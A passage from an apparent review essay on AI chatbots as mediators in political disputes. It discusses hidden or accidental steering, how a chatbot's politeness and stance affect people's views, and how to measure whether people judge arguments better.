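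This seems to contradict the charity experiment, where facilitators made unusual proposals too prominent. Group size may explain the difference, because a model can more easily omit one person's view when summarising 300 people than when summarising three. The Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minorities more than their proportional weight, so summaries don't have to neglect them.

### Intended, accidental and concealed steering

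Steering is intended when an operator chooses the direction. For example, the prompt for Walter's depolarising chatbot told it to make clear that it considered the moderate position best. People can object to that aim, but they can discuss it if the operator publishes the instructions.

Steering is accidental when nobody chose the direction. It may come from the way a model summarises, the arguments it makes most fluently, or a tendency to agree with some people more readily than others. The shift away from the Global Fund for Women appears to be accidental, if it is real. Operators have to measure outcomes to find this kind of steering, because rereading the prompt won't reveal it. One simple test is to run the same dispute twice, swapping the two sides' names and speaking order, and compare what the mediator concedes. Another is to swap the political positions while keeping the arguments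 equally strong.

Steering is concealed when the operator knows about it and participants do not. A company might present a mediator as neutral after instructing it to favour a policy that benefits the company. An operator that discovers an accidental bias and does not disclose it is also concealing steering. Users may have little chance of noticing. Frantzi and colleagues cite research in which biased writing assistants changed people's attitudes without their awareness.

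Publishing the system prompt would not always expose hidden steering, because an operator can also change a model's behaviour through training. Elbouanani and colleagues trained copies of one Qwen model on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI, and tested both copies with identical prompts. The Wikipedia version was 13.1 percentage points more likely to yield to left-wing users than to right-wing ones, while the Grokipedia version was 1.2 points less likely to. The direction of a mediator's bias can therefore change when a developer updates the model, even if its instructions stay the same.

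### People steer discussions too

Defenders of AI mediators can reply that human moderators also influence discussions. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, ran an experiment during a real group decision and found that moderators could significantly change participants' attitudes and behaviour by expressing their views in a limited way. They warned that interest groups could use this to hijack deliberation. But those moderators openly supported an option, so the experiment does not show how much a moderator who is trying to be neutral would influence participants.

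People don't necessarily sway one another in discussions either. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues invited a nationally representative sample of Tanzanian voters to discuss how the country should use its natural gas revenues. Deliberation increased support for measures such as independent oversight and limits on government borrowing, but the researchers found no evidence that facilitators or fellow group members caused the increase.

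Removing the mediator does not make a discussion neutral. In *Deliberation and Polarization*, 216 participants divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation, and deliberation consistently moved their choices towards benchmarks of fairness. In other groups, the person who speaks first or most often may anchor everyone else's judgement. Parisi and colleagues compare facilitated groups with groups left alone, so they measure the difference a facilitator makes, not how far the result departs from a fair one. If a confident member usually gets their way, a facilitator that steers the group away from that member's proposal may be correcting a bias.

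This reply is a convincing defence of using a mediator in one discussion, but it is less convincing for a platform that uses the same model in thousands. Suppose 1,000 human moderators each push their group 5 percentage points towards or away from a charity, in random directions. Most of their effects cancel, so the average push is typically about 0.16 points (5 / √1000). If one model pushes every group 5 points in the same direction, the average push is still 5 points. However, a developer who finds that bias can correct it in every discussion at once, which nobody could do with 1,000 human moderators.

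## Does changing only the style change what people conclude?

Each of the five conflict styles changes a mediator's arguments as well as its tone, so comparing them can't show which of the two affected readers. To isolate style, researchers need chatbots that use the same model, discuss the same topic and all argue against the participant, but differ in how politely they do it. They also have to check that the prompts took effect. If a model told to be blunt keeps hedging, the experiment compares two polite chatbots, and finding no difference is weak evidence that style doesn't matter. Researchers also need a control group, because people who give extreme answers tend to give more moderate ones when asked again, even if the chatbot has no effect.

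A prompt can change a chatbot's manner (how it words its points), its stance (the side it takes relative to the user) or the user's task (what the user has to do). Suppose a chatbot is arguing against the death penalty with Dana, who supports it. Telling her that a study she cites "proves nothing" rather than "may not settle the matter" changes the chatbot's manner. If it starts defending the death penalty, its stance changes. If it asks Dana to make the case for abolition herself, her task changes. An instruction as short as "be collaborative" may change all three.

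### Polite and blunt counterarguments

Hruschka and Appel came close to testing style alone. Their unreceptive bot, receptive bot and active-listening version, which mostly added questions, all ran on the same model and argued against the participant's most extreme view. The topics were aid to Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. Each chat opened with the opinion the participant had written beforehand, and participants had to send at least six messages.

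The first experiment had 508 participants, all Democrats or Republicans. The second had 527, who roughly matched the US population in age, gender and race. It left out the bot that was receptive without active listening, so that the other groups would be larger. The prompts clearly took effect. Software scored the chatbots' receptiveness, and participants in the second experiment also rated how well the chatbot had listened. On that rating, the listening bot scored 3.5 standard deviations above the unreceptive one.

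Across both experiments, chatting with the listening bot moderated people's positions by 0.27 standard deviations more than the control group's chat about firefighters did, and chatting with the unreceptive bot did so by 0.28. Both effects amount to moving about 0.3 points closer to the middle of the scale, so Dana would go from 4 to about 3.7. But the two bots had very different effects on how people felt about their opponents.

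| Outcome | Listening bot's advantage over the firefighter chat | Listening bot's advantage over the unreceptive bot |
|---|---|---|
| More moderate position | 0.27 | no clear difference |
| Warmer feelings towards someone who disagrees | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Better opinion of that person's character | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Willingness to talk to such a person | not compared | 0.29 |

All the figures are in standard deviations. The researchers measured opinions of character by asking how selfish, hypocritical, mean, open-minded, intelligent and empathetic someone who disagreed would be.

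Style could still affect people's positions by up to 0.2 standard deviations, which is most of the effect of counterarguing itself. The direct comparison of the two bots found a difference of 0.04, with a margin of error of about 0.16. The first experiment alone also found no significant difference in positions between any of its four groups, so the evidence that counterarguing works depends on combining the first and second experiments.

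An unreceptive chatbot seems to make people colder towards their opponents. Warmth ratings were 0.55 higher after the listening bot than after the unreceptive one, but only 0.23 higher than after the firefighter chat, so this harm seems to account for more than half of the 0.55 gap. The character ratings don't show the same harm. In the first experiment, the bot that was receptive without active listening left people no warmer than the firefighter chat did. Perhaps polite wording mainly avoids giving offence and the questions are what make people warmer, but with only about 127 people per group, that experiment can't establish this.

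The listening bot also raised intellectual humility, a person's readiness to recognise the limits of what they know, by 0.26 standard deviations. Participants rated themselves on statements such as "I am open to new information" about the issue. Those who reported more humility also tended to moderate their positions more, though the link was weak (*r* = 0.18). In the second experiment, Hruschka and Appel estimated that the listening bot reduced issue polarisation by 0.04 points by increasing humility. That effect is tiny, and the order of events is uncertain, since people may describe themselves as open-minded because they have just changed their minds.

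If the listening bot made people humbler and humility made them more moderate, it should have changed positions more than the unreceptive bot did, but it didn't. The unreceptive bot may have made up the difference by arguing more forcefully. Another possibility is that how open people say they are to new information has little to do with how they treat it.

Participants copied the bot's manner. Their own messages were 0.61 standard deviations more receptive with the listening bot than with the unreceptive one. But when they then replied to another participant's opinion on a different topic, the groups wrote equally receptively. This is a reason for caution about their stated willingness to talk to opponents.

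### What the prompts left uncontrolled

Each of Hruschka and Appel's bots generated its own counterarguments during the chat. A bot told to hedge might write to Dana that "other factors could perhaps explain some of the fall in murders". One told not to hedge might write that murders also fell in states without the death penalty, which is a fact the hedged message leaves out. A bot that ends each message with a question may also have less room for argument.

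These differences could hide an effect of style. If politeness makes people more willing to listen but also weakens the bot's arguments, the two effects could cancel out and leave both bots equally persuasive. In a stricter experiment, researchers would write the arguments once, have a model reword each one politely and bluntly, and ask independent raters whether the reasons were still the same.

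Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues found that a respectful tone didn't change people's positions, and Argyle and colleagues found the same for an assistant that reworded messages. Both results fit the idea that manner has little effect on positions. But in Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues' experiment, evidence didn't change positions either, so there was no persuasive effect for tone to strengthen or weaken. Hruschka and Appel also found no effect of manner, and their result is more informative because their bots did change positions.

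The firefighter chat was also on a different topic, so the control group did not spend several minutes thinking about gun regulation or Ukraine. Part of the 0.27 may come from that thinking rather than from the counterarguments. The researchers measured the effects right after the chat, so we don't know how long any of them lasted.

### Arguing for or against one's own view

*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) varied both the style of the dialogue and the side participants had to argue. Of the 527 Americans in the experiment, 469 talked to GPT-5.1 about an issue such as postal voting or oil drilling. They had to imagine an outspoken acquaintance at a party and take the opposite position, which meant defending their own opinion if the acquaintance disagreed with them and arguing against it if the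 acquaintance shared it. The other 58 wrote an essay for or against their own view without AI.

The chatbot played the acquaintance in either a debate or a discussion. In a debate it took a tone like "No offense, but..." and kept trying to win. In a discussion it took a tone like "Help me see what I'm missing..." and looked for common ground.

In a study by Zhu and colleagues, people who defended their own view moved 0.20 standard deviations further towards the other side than people who argued against their own view. They also narrowed the gap between their opinions of the two camps by 0.21 more. The researchers had expected the opposite, based on classroom studies.

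This is probably because a participant's role determines which arguments they hear. If Dana defends the death penalty, GPT-5.1 gives her a fluent case for abolition. If she has to argue for abolition, she must think of Luis's reasons herself while the model supplies better versions of her own. The experiment therefore changed the participant's task and the chatbot's stance together, but a comparison with the essay writers suggests that the stance mattered. Compared with essay writers given the same task, people who used the chatbot felt they understood the other side better by 0.74 standard deviations when they defended their own view, and less well by 0.53 when they argued against it. When people argued against their own view, hearing a capable model defend it seems to have undone some of the benefit of the exercise.

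Those two figures are imprecise because the essay groups were small. The task may also work better than it appears, because 17% of the people told to argue against their own view did not do so, and Zhu and colleagues kept them in the main analysis to preserve random assignment.

Style made a statistically significant difference only for people who argued against their own view. Among them, discussion led to warmer feelings towards the other camp, more empathy and stronger support for democratic norms than debate did, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Zhu and colleagues report no such gain in how far people changed their position. They did not adjust their significance tests for the number of outcomes. The chatbots also differed in goal as well as style, since one tried to win and the other sought common ground.

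These results are hard to reconcile with Hruschka and Appel's, because their participants were also defending their own views, yet the bot's manner had a large effect on how they felt. The difference between the bots may explain this. Hruschka and Appel told their unreceptive bot to avoid phrases that signal openness. Zhu and colleagues' debating bot played a character in a game and, like their discussing bot, commented at the end on the merits of the participant's arguments. People may tolerate a vigorous opponent as long as it acknowledges their points.

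### Empathy two weeks later

Zhu and colleagues invited participants back after 14 days to do the same task on a different topic, and 350 completed both sessions. Among those who argued against their own view with the chatbot, the general tendency to see things from others' perspectives did not change significantly during either session, but it rose by 0.17 standard deviations between the two. Zhu and colleagues compare this to a sleeper effect, in which a message gains influence over time as people forget their reasons for discounting it. Participants may have forgotten the model's eloquent support for their own side sooner than the opposing arguments they had worked out themselves.

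The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Zhu and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance, and the comparison with people who did the task without AI involves a group of only ten. About a third of participants dropped out between sessions, and women and Republicans were more likely to leave. Over the whole study, neither role produced a significant change in this kind of empathy.

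The immediate benefits of defending one's own view did not extend to other issues or clearly last. People's positions on three issues they had not discussed stayed the same. By the start of the second session, the gap between their opinions of the two camps had widened again, although the questions were now about opponents on a new topic.

### Chatbots that oppose, agree or give both sides

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the chatbot's stance more directly. They asked 83 students whether economic growth helps environmental protection. A chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model several generations old, then opposed whatever the student said, agreed with it, or gave one argument for each side. All the students had the same task, and the opposing bot was courteous, opening its replies with phrases such as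 "I understand, but I disagree".

After the chat, 59% of students who had talked to the opposing bot had changed their answer, compared with 33% for the agreeing bot and 31% for the balanced one. A change could mean switching sides or just becoming unsure. Only the difference between the opposing and balanced bots was statistically significant, and it would not have been if the researchers had corrected for making three comparisons. Because the opposing bot disagreed with everything, it changed sides whenever the student did, so if it had won Dana over to abolition, it would have started to argue for the death penalty. Some students noticed the bot changing sides.

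Students trusted the opposing bot least, rating it 4.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.5 for the balanced bot. The chatbot that changed the most minds was not the one people liked best, which was also true in Walter's experiment on Ukraine.

Every student then discussed the same question with a research assistant, who disagreed with them using a prepared set of arguments. Students who had talked to the agreeing bot expressed agreement in 49% of exchanges, compared with 31% for those who had talked to the opposing bot. The researchers treated the 502 exchanges as independent, although they came from only 83 people, so the difference is less certain than their test implies.

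The students' comments about the assistant bear more directly on judgement. Among students with a good impression of the assistant, 68% of those who had met the opposing bot praised the quality of its reasoning. Those who had met the other bots mostly mentioned friendliness, although the assistant drew on the same arguments with everyone. Being argued with may make people pay more attention to reasons, but the evidence is weak because there were fewer than 20 comments of this kind in each group.

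People usually expect political disagreement to come from the other party. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) gave a chatbot both a party and a position, so that it could disagree with participants as a member of their own party or agree with them as a member of the other. It reports that conversations that defy people's expectations in this way reduce polarisation.

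### Adding missing views to a group

A mediator in a group can choose whether to introduce views that nobody present holds, even though it can't oppose or support everyone. *Consensus or Diversity?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a bot that introduced such views with one that summarised what the group already thought. At Delft University of Technology, 16 students in groups of four discussed whether homeowners should have to make their buildings more energy-efficient and whether the Netherlands should expand offshore wind power. Each group had a different bot for each topic. The chat paused every two and a half minutes for the bot to post a message.

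The bot that added missing views drew on a Dutch survey of more than 12,000 people. The researchers had grouped the answers into typical characters, each with a background and a set of arguments. The bot picked a character whose view was absent from the discussion, introduced the character to the group, and argued from that perspective. The supportive bot summarised the discussion, pointed out common ground, and suggested a compromise or a next step. Both bots used DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese open-weight model, and could look up evidence in the same collection of documents.

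Xia and colleagues studied group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to each other. With the supportive bot, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned, most noticeably a group in which three of the four members had opposed the policy. With the bot that added missing views, most groups became more moderate. Fewer people moved towards their group's view with that bot, though the number moving away from it didn't increase.

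A search for common ground can move a group's average position further from the middle even if no member becomes more extreme. Suppose four people stand at 2, 3, 3 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where low numbers mean opposition to a wind farm. Their average is 3.75. If a summary of common ground leads the person at 7 to move to 4, the average drops to 3, so the group as a whole is more opposed to the wind farm. But the members' average distance from the midpoint of the scale falls from 2.25 to 2, which is an improvement on the usual measure of issue polarisation. The person who moved may have heard a good argument or may have given in to the majority.

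Students felt they learned more and understood other opinions better with the bot that added missing views, but it did not increase their respect or empathy for those opinions. They found the supportive bot better at identifying common ground. With only sixteen students, the study is too small to be conclusive. Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive and did not test the shifts in position for statistical significance. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) offers firmer support for part of the result. In two preregistered experiments, a bot that identified and introduced missing arguments significantly widened the range of arguments in a chatroom.

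### Questions without counterarguments

People may also moderate their views when nobody presents the other side. In *Beyond argumentation* (2025), José Ramón Enríquez of Stanford reports two experiments with 5,000 participants on Socratic dialogue, in which a chatbot asks people about their reasons. Braley (2025) registered the design in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*. The chatbot mainly asks open-ended questions and does not give answers or opinions.

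The first experiment concerned whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns. Some participants answered the Socratic bot's questions. Others wrote a paragraph defending their view without help, talked to a bot that helped them identify and manage their feelings about the issue, or had a bot correct their grammar. The Socratic bot moderated extreme positions significantly more than any of the alternatives. The comparison with the feelings bot is the most useful for designers of mediators because it suggests that asking about reasons moderates positions more than attending to emotions does.

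The second experiment compared the Socratic bot with grammar correction on abortion, handguns and voter ID. People with extreme views again became more moderate. They were also less likely to endorse extreme comments and more likely to donate across party lines, so the change went beyond their answers on a scale. The effect was largest for abortion, where the two parties had initially agreed most. After a month, it had lasted in only some cases and had barely spread to other issues.

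Views became more moderate mainly among people who were unsure of them, had little contact with the other party, or readily took cues from political leaders. People who follow politicians' cues may also follow hints in a chatbot's questions, which raises a concern about steering. Participants felt as much in control of their opinions as those in the other groups, but people often don't notice when something has influenced them.

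After analysing the transcripts, Enríquez attributes the moderation to people considering other perspectives more, not to better arguments. Braley planned to have people and a language model score each participant's main argument from 0 to 6 for clarity, coherence and depth. With 1,500 participants, the first experiment could reliably detect a gain of about 0.3 to 0.55 points, but it might have missed a smaller one. The scores also measure how well people write arguments, which is a different skill from judging other people's. Luis could answer ten good questions about his study and still defend it no better in writing, but come to see that Dana has a point. He could also become more moderate just because the questions made him less sure of himself, without noticing anything new about either study.

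### What manner, stance and task each affect

A chatbot's style has its largest effect on how people feel about their opponents. Even there, prompting a chatbot to be polite may help less than the gap of 0.55 standard deviations suggests. Much of that gap came from a chatbot instructed to be unreceptive, and commercial chatbots are usually polite by default. Adding a paragraph on receptiveness to a commercial chatbot's prompt would probably have an effect closer to the 0.23 advantage over a pleasant chat about firefighters, or less.

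People's positions seem to depend more on the chatbot's stance than on its style. People moderated their views about as much when a blunt chatbot opposed them as when a courteous one did, and Song and colleagues' much smaller experiment suggests the same. But the Socratic experiments show that changing the task can moderate people's views without any open opposition. A group that discussed gun regulation with a bot that took no side would have made Hruschka and Appel's results easier to interpret.

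A mediator between Dana and Luis is not supposed to take a side, but it takes a stance on individual points whenever it questions one claim and accepts another. If these stances affect people's positions more than courtesy does, designers should worry more about which points the mediator challenges than how gently it challenges them. Greater politeness would probably help Dana and Luis stay on speaking terms, but it would do little to correct a mediator that challenged only one of them.

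Higher humility scores, comments about good reasoning and greater consideration of other perspectives are encouraging, but none of these experiments measured discernment. A chatbot that moderated Dana's position may have left her as impressed by a bad study as she was before.

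## Does a higher rating for an argument mean better judgement?

A mediator can raise people's ratings of an argument by helping them notice a good reason or by making a bad one sound better. Govers and colleagues' cooperative mediators scored well on perceived argument strength. Whether that is a good sign depends on what the scale measures and on whether people who give higher ratings also reach better conclusions.

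### What the rating scale measures

In 2011, Zhao, Strasser and colleagues published the usual scale for rating arguments. Until then, many researchers had asked people to list their thoughts about a message and then sorted those thoughts into favourable and unfavourable ones, which is slow. With the scale, people instead answer nine questions about whether the reason in a message is believable, convincing and important to them, whether it made them think about doing or not doing what the message recommends, how much they agree with it, and whether it is strong or weak. The researchers tested the scale on messages against drugs and smoking, and checked that the answers correlated with each other and that the total score was consistent with people's thoughts and attitudes.

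Those checks suit a health campaign, whose designers want to know which message will work, but they suit a dispute less well. Dana agrees with almost any argument for the death penalty, so the question about agreement raises her scores for her own side's arguments, whether or not they are good.

People do, however, tend to give better arguments higher scores on this scale. *An exploratory test of an intuitive evaluation method of perceived argument strength* (Hornikx, 2022) compared the scale with a new measure of people's intuitive reactions. Ratings on the older scale predicted whether people accepted the claim an argument supported, and reflected differences in quality that the researchers had built into the arguments. The intuitive measure did not prove valid. People may also give arguments higher scores for reasons other than quality.

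A check of this kind also depends on how researchers decide which arguments are good. The psychologists Petty and Cacioppo, whose materials many persuasion experiments have used, defined a strong message as one that produces mostly favourable thoughts in people told to think about it. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’* (2002) recounts an objection from the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe. If strong arguments failed to persuade careful readers, researchers using this definition would conclude that the arguments had not been strong, rather than that their theory was wrong. The definition causes a similar problem for mediation, because a bad argument would count as strong if a mediator made it appealing. Researchers therefore need a standard of quality that does not depend on the audience's reaction.

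Ratings do not even reliably predict which message persuades more people. In 2018, O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between two messages. The message that people expected to be more persuasive was more persuasive in 58% of them, which was not significantly better than chance. The review covered persuasiveness ratings in general, not just the 2011 scale, but the questions used in those ratings overlap a good deal with the scale's.

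This result seems to conflict with a meta-analysis from 2007, in which Dillard, Weber and Vail found an average correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of a message and its effect on them. Both findings can be true. Suppose three people read a mediator's reply A and three others read reply B:

| | Ratings | Points each reader moves | Average rating | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 5, 4, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 2 |
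| Reply B | 4, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 2 | 3 | 3 |

Within each group, the readers who gave higher ratings changed their views more, and across all six readers the correlation is 0.45. Yet reply A has the higher average rating and changes readers' views less. The correlation helps predict which readers a reply will persuade, but a developer can't use it to choose between replies.

### Higher ratings with less discernment

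Even a scale that predicted persuasion perfectly would not measure judgement, because people can find a bad argument persuasive. Discernment comes closer, since it compares ratings of strong and weak arguments. Suppose Dana rates arguments against the death penalty from 1 to 5, and then meets one of three mediators:

| Dana's ratings of opposing arguments | Strong | Weak | Average | Discernment |
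|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| After a mediator that makes every argument sound reasonable | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| After a mediator that explains what is wrong with the weak ones | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| After a mediator that explains what is right about the strong ones | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

A change in the average rating doesn't show whether discernment has gone up or down. If ratings of strong arguments change by *s* and ratings of weak ones by *w*, the average changes by (*s* + *w*)/2 and discernment by *s* − *w*. The mediator that makes everything sound reasonable raises Dana's ratings by 1.5 points and makes her look much more open-minded, but she can no longer tell the strong arguments from the weak. The mediator that exposes flaws doubles her discernment but lowers her average rating of the other side. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the first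 mediator had done best.

Lower ratings went with better judgement in an experiment on false claims about masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. *The Challenge of Debunking Health Misinformation in Dynamic Social Media Conversations* reports how strong people found the arguments of a user who spread such claims. People who saw only the false claim gave the arguments an average of 2.75, while people who also saw another user correct it gave them 1.95. When the first user answered with more misinformation, the average was 2.12, not significantly higher than with the correction alone. But a correction that made people doubt everything would produce the same drop. Because the user was wrong, the ratings can't show whether readers would have recognised a sound argument from the same person.

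Measuring discernment takes large samples, because people often see little difference between strong and weak arguments. In *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion*, arguments set up to seem strong scored only 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on a nine-point scale of persuasiveness than those set up to seem weak, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2. If each person rated a single argument, an experiment would need about 1,000 people in each of four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that a mediator had halved a gap of 0.7 points. Asking each person to rate several arguments would reduce that number.

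### A hiring task with one right answer

Researchers can avoid ratings altogether by giving people a problem with a correct solution, such as the hiring task that Córdova and colleagues set their groups of three. The best candidate for a faculty post was the one with the most "exceptional" attributes. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as citations or teaching. Every member saw the same four, plus two that nobody else in the group could see. The numbers of exceptional attributes were as follows:

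| What a person can see | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four shared attributes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 1's sheet | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2's sheet | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3's sheet | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All ten attributes | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The three sheets point to three different candidates, so a vote before the discussion would end in a tie. One member starts with the right answer but has no way of knowing it. Even if members 1 and 2 share everything, the group needs to hear from member 3 that A is exceptional at collaborations, because without that fact all three candidates have three exceptional attributes. Groups usually do badly at such tasks because they spend their time discussing what everyone already knows.

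GPT-5's help raised the share of groups that answered correctly from 33% to 57%. This made the odds of a correct answer 2.7 times as high, but the uncertainty range is 1.2 to 6.3, so the true benefit could be modest or very large.

After each participant's message, one copy of the model scored from 0 to 100 how helpful a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or a counterargument would be. If the highest score was above 70, another copy wrote that message. For a counterargument, it was told to name the group's current favourite, pick a rival and give strong reasons for the rival. The model had no information about who the best candidate was, so it would also have challenged groups that had settled early on the right one. Groups still did better overall, which suggests that a mediator can help people judge by making them check their reasons, even if it sometimes argues for the wrong side.

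This improvement did not show up in the participants' own ratings. Groups with and without a facilitator gave similar answers when asked whether they had pooled their information and weighed the options. Participants also rated a facilitator that addressed the whole group significantly higher on seven of eight questions than one that messaged each member privately, although the same number of groups reached the right answer with each.

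Better discussion does not guarantee better decisions either. Córdova and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model got groups to share more information but did not reliably improve their accuracy.

### Reading arguments for both answers

Most readers of an online dispute have no private facts to share and must decide which of two people making opposing claims to believe. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this with debates between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The setup comes from AI safety research, where researchers have proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do.

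The debates covered 100 claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. In a debate about supersonic aircraft, for example, one copy argued that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the other argued that the policy was exploratory research. The first claim was true and the second false. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose the statement they believed, read the debate and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

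Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. Another group questioned a single chatbot that argued for one answer, which was correct about half the time. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, and Carro and colleagues report that this one-sided advice made people more confident but not more accurate. A courteous persuader could also make Dana more confident but not more accurate, and she might feel that she had learned a lot.

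Guessing could account for up to about half of the 16-point gain from debate. People started at 41.3%, which is worse than chance, so if many of them had simply guessed again, the group would have moved up towards 50%. Three other groups rose from between 50% and 52% to between 54% and 63% after reading debates, but none of those gains was significant after correction for multiple tests. In one of these groups, people answered a new question about the same general topic after the debate. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is encouraging but not clearly better than guessing. All the groups improved, so debate probably helps, though by less than 16 points.

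Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which stayed at about 62% to 63% in groups of two to four people with a neutral coordinator. When Carro and colleagues instead combined people's separate answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the person's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion may have helped in the hiring task because members knew different things, whereas everyone in these groups had read the same debate. A mediator that gets Dana and Luis's readers talking may therefore do little to improve their judgement unless some of them know something the others do not.

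People face a harder problem when they know which answer the AI favours. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants guessed, talked to a chatbot and answered again, knowing that the chatbot was usually but not always right. Half of them also read a model-written argument for each answer before the conversation.

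Those who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and those who had only talked to the chatbot were right 69% of the time. The difference was not significant, and neither group did better than the chatbot, which was right 75% of the time when asked directly. But people who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, though the difference was highly significant (*p* < 0.001).

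Reading both arguments seems to have made people defer less to the chatbot. On average, people who started undecided ended the conversation about 74% confident in the chatbot's answer if they had read both arguments, and about 83% confident if they had not. Those who had read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall, even though the 74% average nearly matched how often the chatbot was right (three times in four). Their Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the others (lower is better). An average of 74% can include many people who were confident in the wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues also point out that deferring confidently to a source produces a good score when the source is usually right. Greater caution would help more with a less reliable chatbot.

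People reached the right answer in 72 conversations where the chatbot's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they caught the chatbot contradicting itself, pieced the answer together by questioning it in different ways, or both. In another 20, the chatbot changed to the right answer. The experiment used OpenAI models from 2023. A current model would contradict itself less often, so its remaining mistakes would be harder to catch.

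A mediator might instead suggest what people should check. Recchia and colleagues tried this in a second experiment. 106 freelancers read a model's answer to each of 48 questions, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received the model's suggestions about what to look up. Freelancers with suggestions were right 73% of the time, and those without were right 74% of the time. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

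### Can a model tell strong arguments from weak ones?

A mediator must recognise weak arguments before it can explain what is wrong with them. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four experiments on how people form political opinions. One of the original experiments paired strong or weak arguments for a policy with strong or weak arguments against it, so a good judge should have favoured whichever side had the stronger arguments. Only o3-mini and Mistral Small 4 showed some of the expected pattern on oil drilling, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash did on the DREAM Act, a proposed US immigration law.

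Another experiment kept the arguments the same and changed only the information around them, such as which party supported the policy. Most of the models' ratings of the two sides still varied a good deal. A mediator that did this might praise an argument when Dana's party made it and criticise the same argument when Luis's did.

Pate and colleagues also tested whether support for a policy was higher when the arguments for it were rated better than those against it. They used Kendall's tau, a statistic that equals 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For people, tau was 0.79 in one experiment and 0.90 in another. For the models, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 in the first and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the second. The models' lower scores are weaker evidence against them than they seem, because someone who rates every argument by whether they like its conclusion would also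 show a very close match between opinions and ratings. The human scores may therefore partly reflect bias.

de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, compared models with professional annotators. They collected 51 debates, most of them between a person and a model, and had five annotators score the arguments. The annotators considered whether an argument gave reasons, whether those reasons were consistent, relevant and supportive, and whether it dealt with counterarguments. They agreed closely on these points, at 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Four newer models then scored the same debates. Their agreement with the annotators reached about 0.6 at best and fell to zero on some criteria.

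The models' scores also often didn't match their choice of winner. On average, the models picked the side they had given more points only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for people. People called 24% of the debates a draw, while the models almost never did. A mediator that rarely calls a draw might pick a winner between Dana's study and Luis's when both are equally weak. But people agreed much less about who had won (0.41) than about the quality of the arguments, so the models had no firm standard to match.

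The debating models could still be persuasive. When de Wynter and Yuan gave GPT-4 Turbo a set of formal rules for debate, 11% of its human opponents said they had changed their minds, compared with 3% for an ordinary ChatGPT. The groups were small, at 28 and 10 debates. A model may therefore be able to persuade people with an argument it could not reliably assess.

Most of these models were small or are now old, and a stronger one might judge arguments much better. Carro and colleagues' experiments give mixed evidence on how a model judge's size and age matter. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's score rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a very small Google model, fell from 72% to 48%. The two larger models had already learned many of the facts, so their high scores don't show that they can spot a bad argument about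 facts they haven't learned.

### Judging well when there is no right answer

Dana and Luis's dispute is partly about whether executions deter murderers, which is a factual question. A mediator that helps people compare evidence in an experiment might also help them compare the two studies. But the dispute is also moral, and researchers can't score that part as right or wrong. Even if Dana and Luis came to agree that executions don't deter anyone, Dana may still think that murderers deserve to die, and Luis may still think that the state should never kill.

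Even the hiring task would have become a dispute about values if Córdova and colleagues had let participants decide what makes a good professor, since one member might care most about teaching and another about publications. The researchers removed that disagreement by telling everyone to count exceptional attributes. They also told the model not to say which attributes mattered more. They acknowledge that it is still an open question whether such a facilitator helps when there is no correct answer.

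Judging well in such a dispute might mean recognising flaws that don't depend on the conclusion. An argument for or against the death penalty can contradict itself, give irrelevant reasons or ignore an obvious objection. De Wynter and Yuan's annotators agreed closely about flaws of this kind, and the weak arguments in Deans-Browne and colleagues' experiment were weak because they contradicted themselves. Researchers can therefore measure discernment without deciding who is right about the death penalty. However, they can't use this standard to rank two arguments that are both free of such flaws but rest on opposite values.

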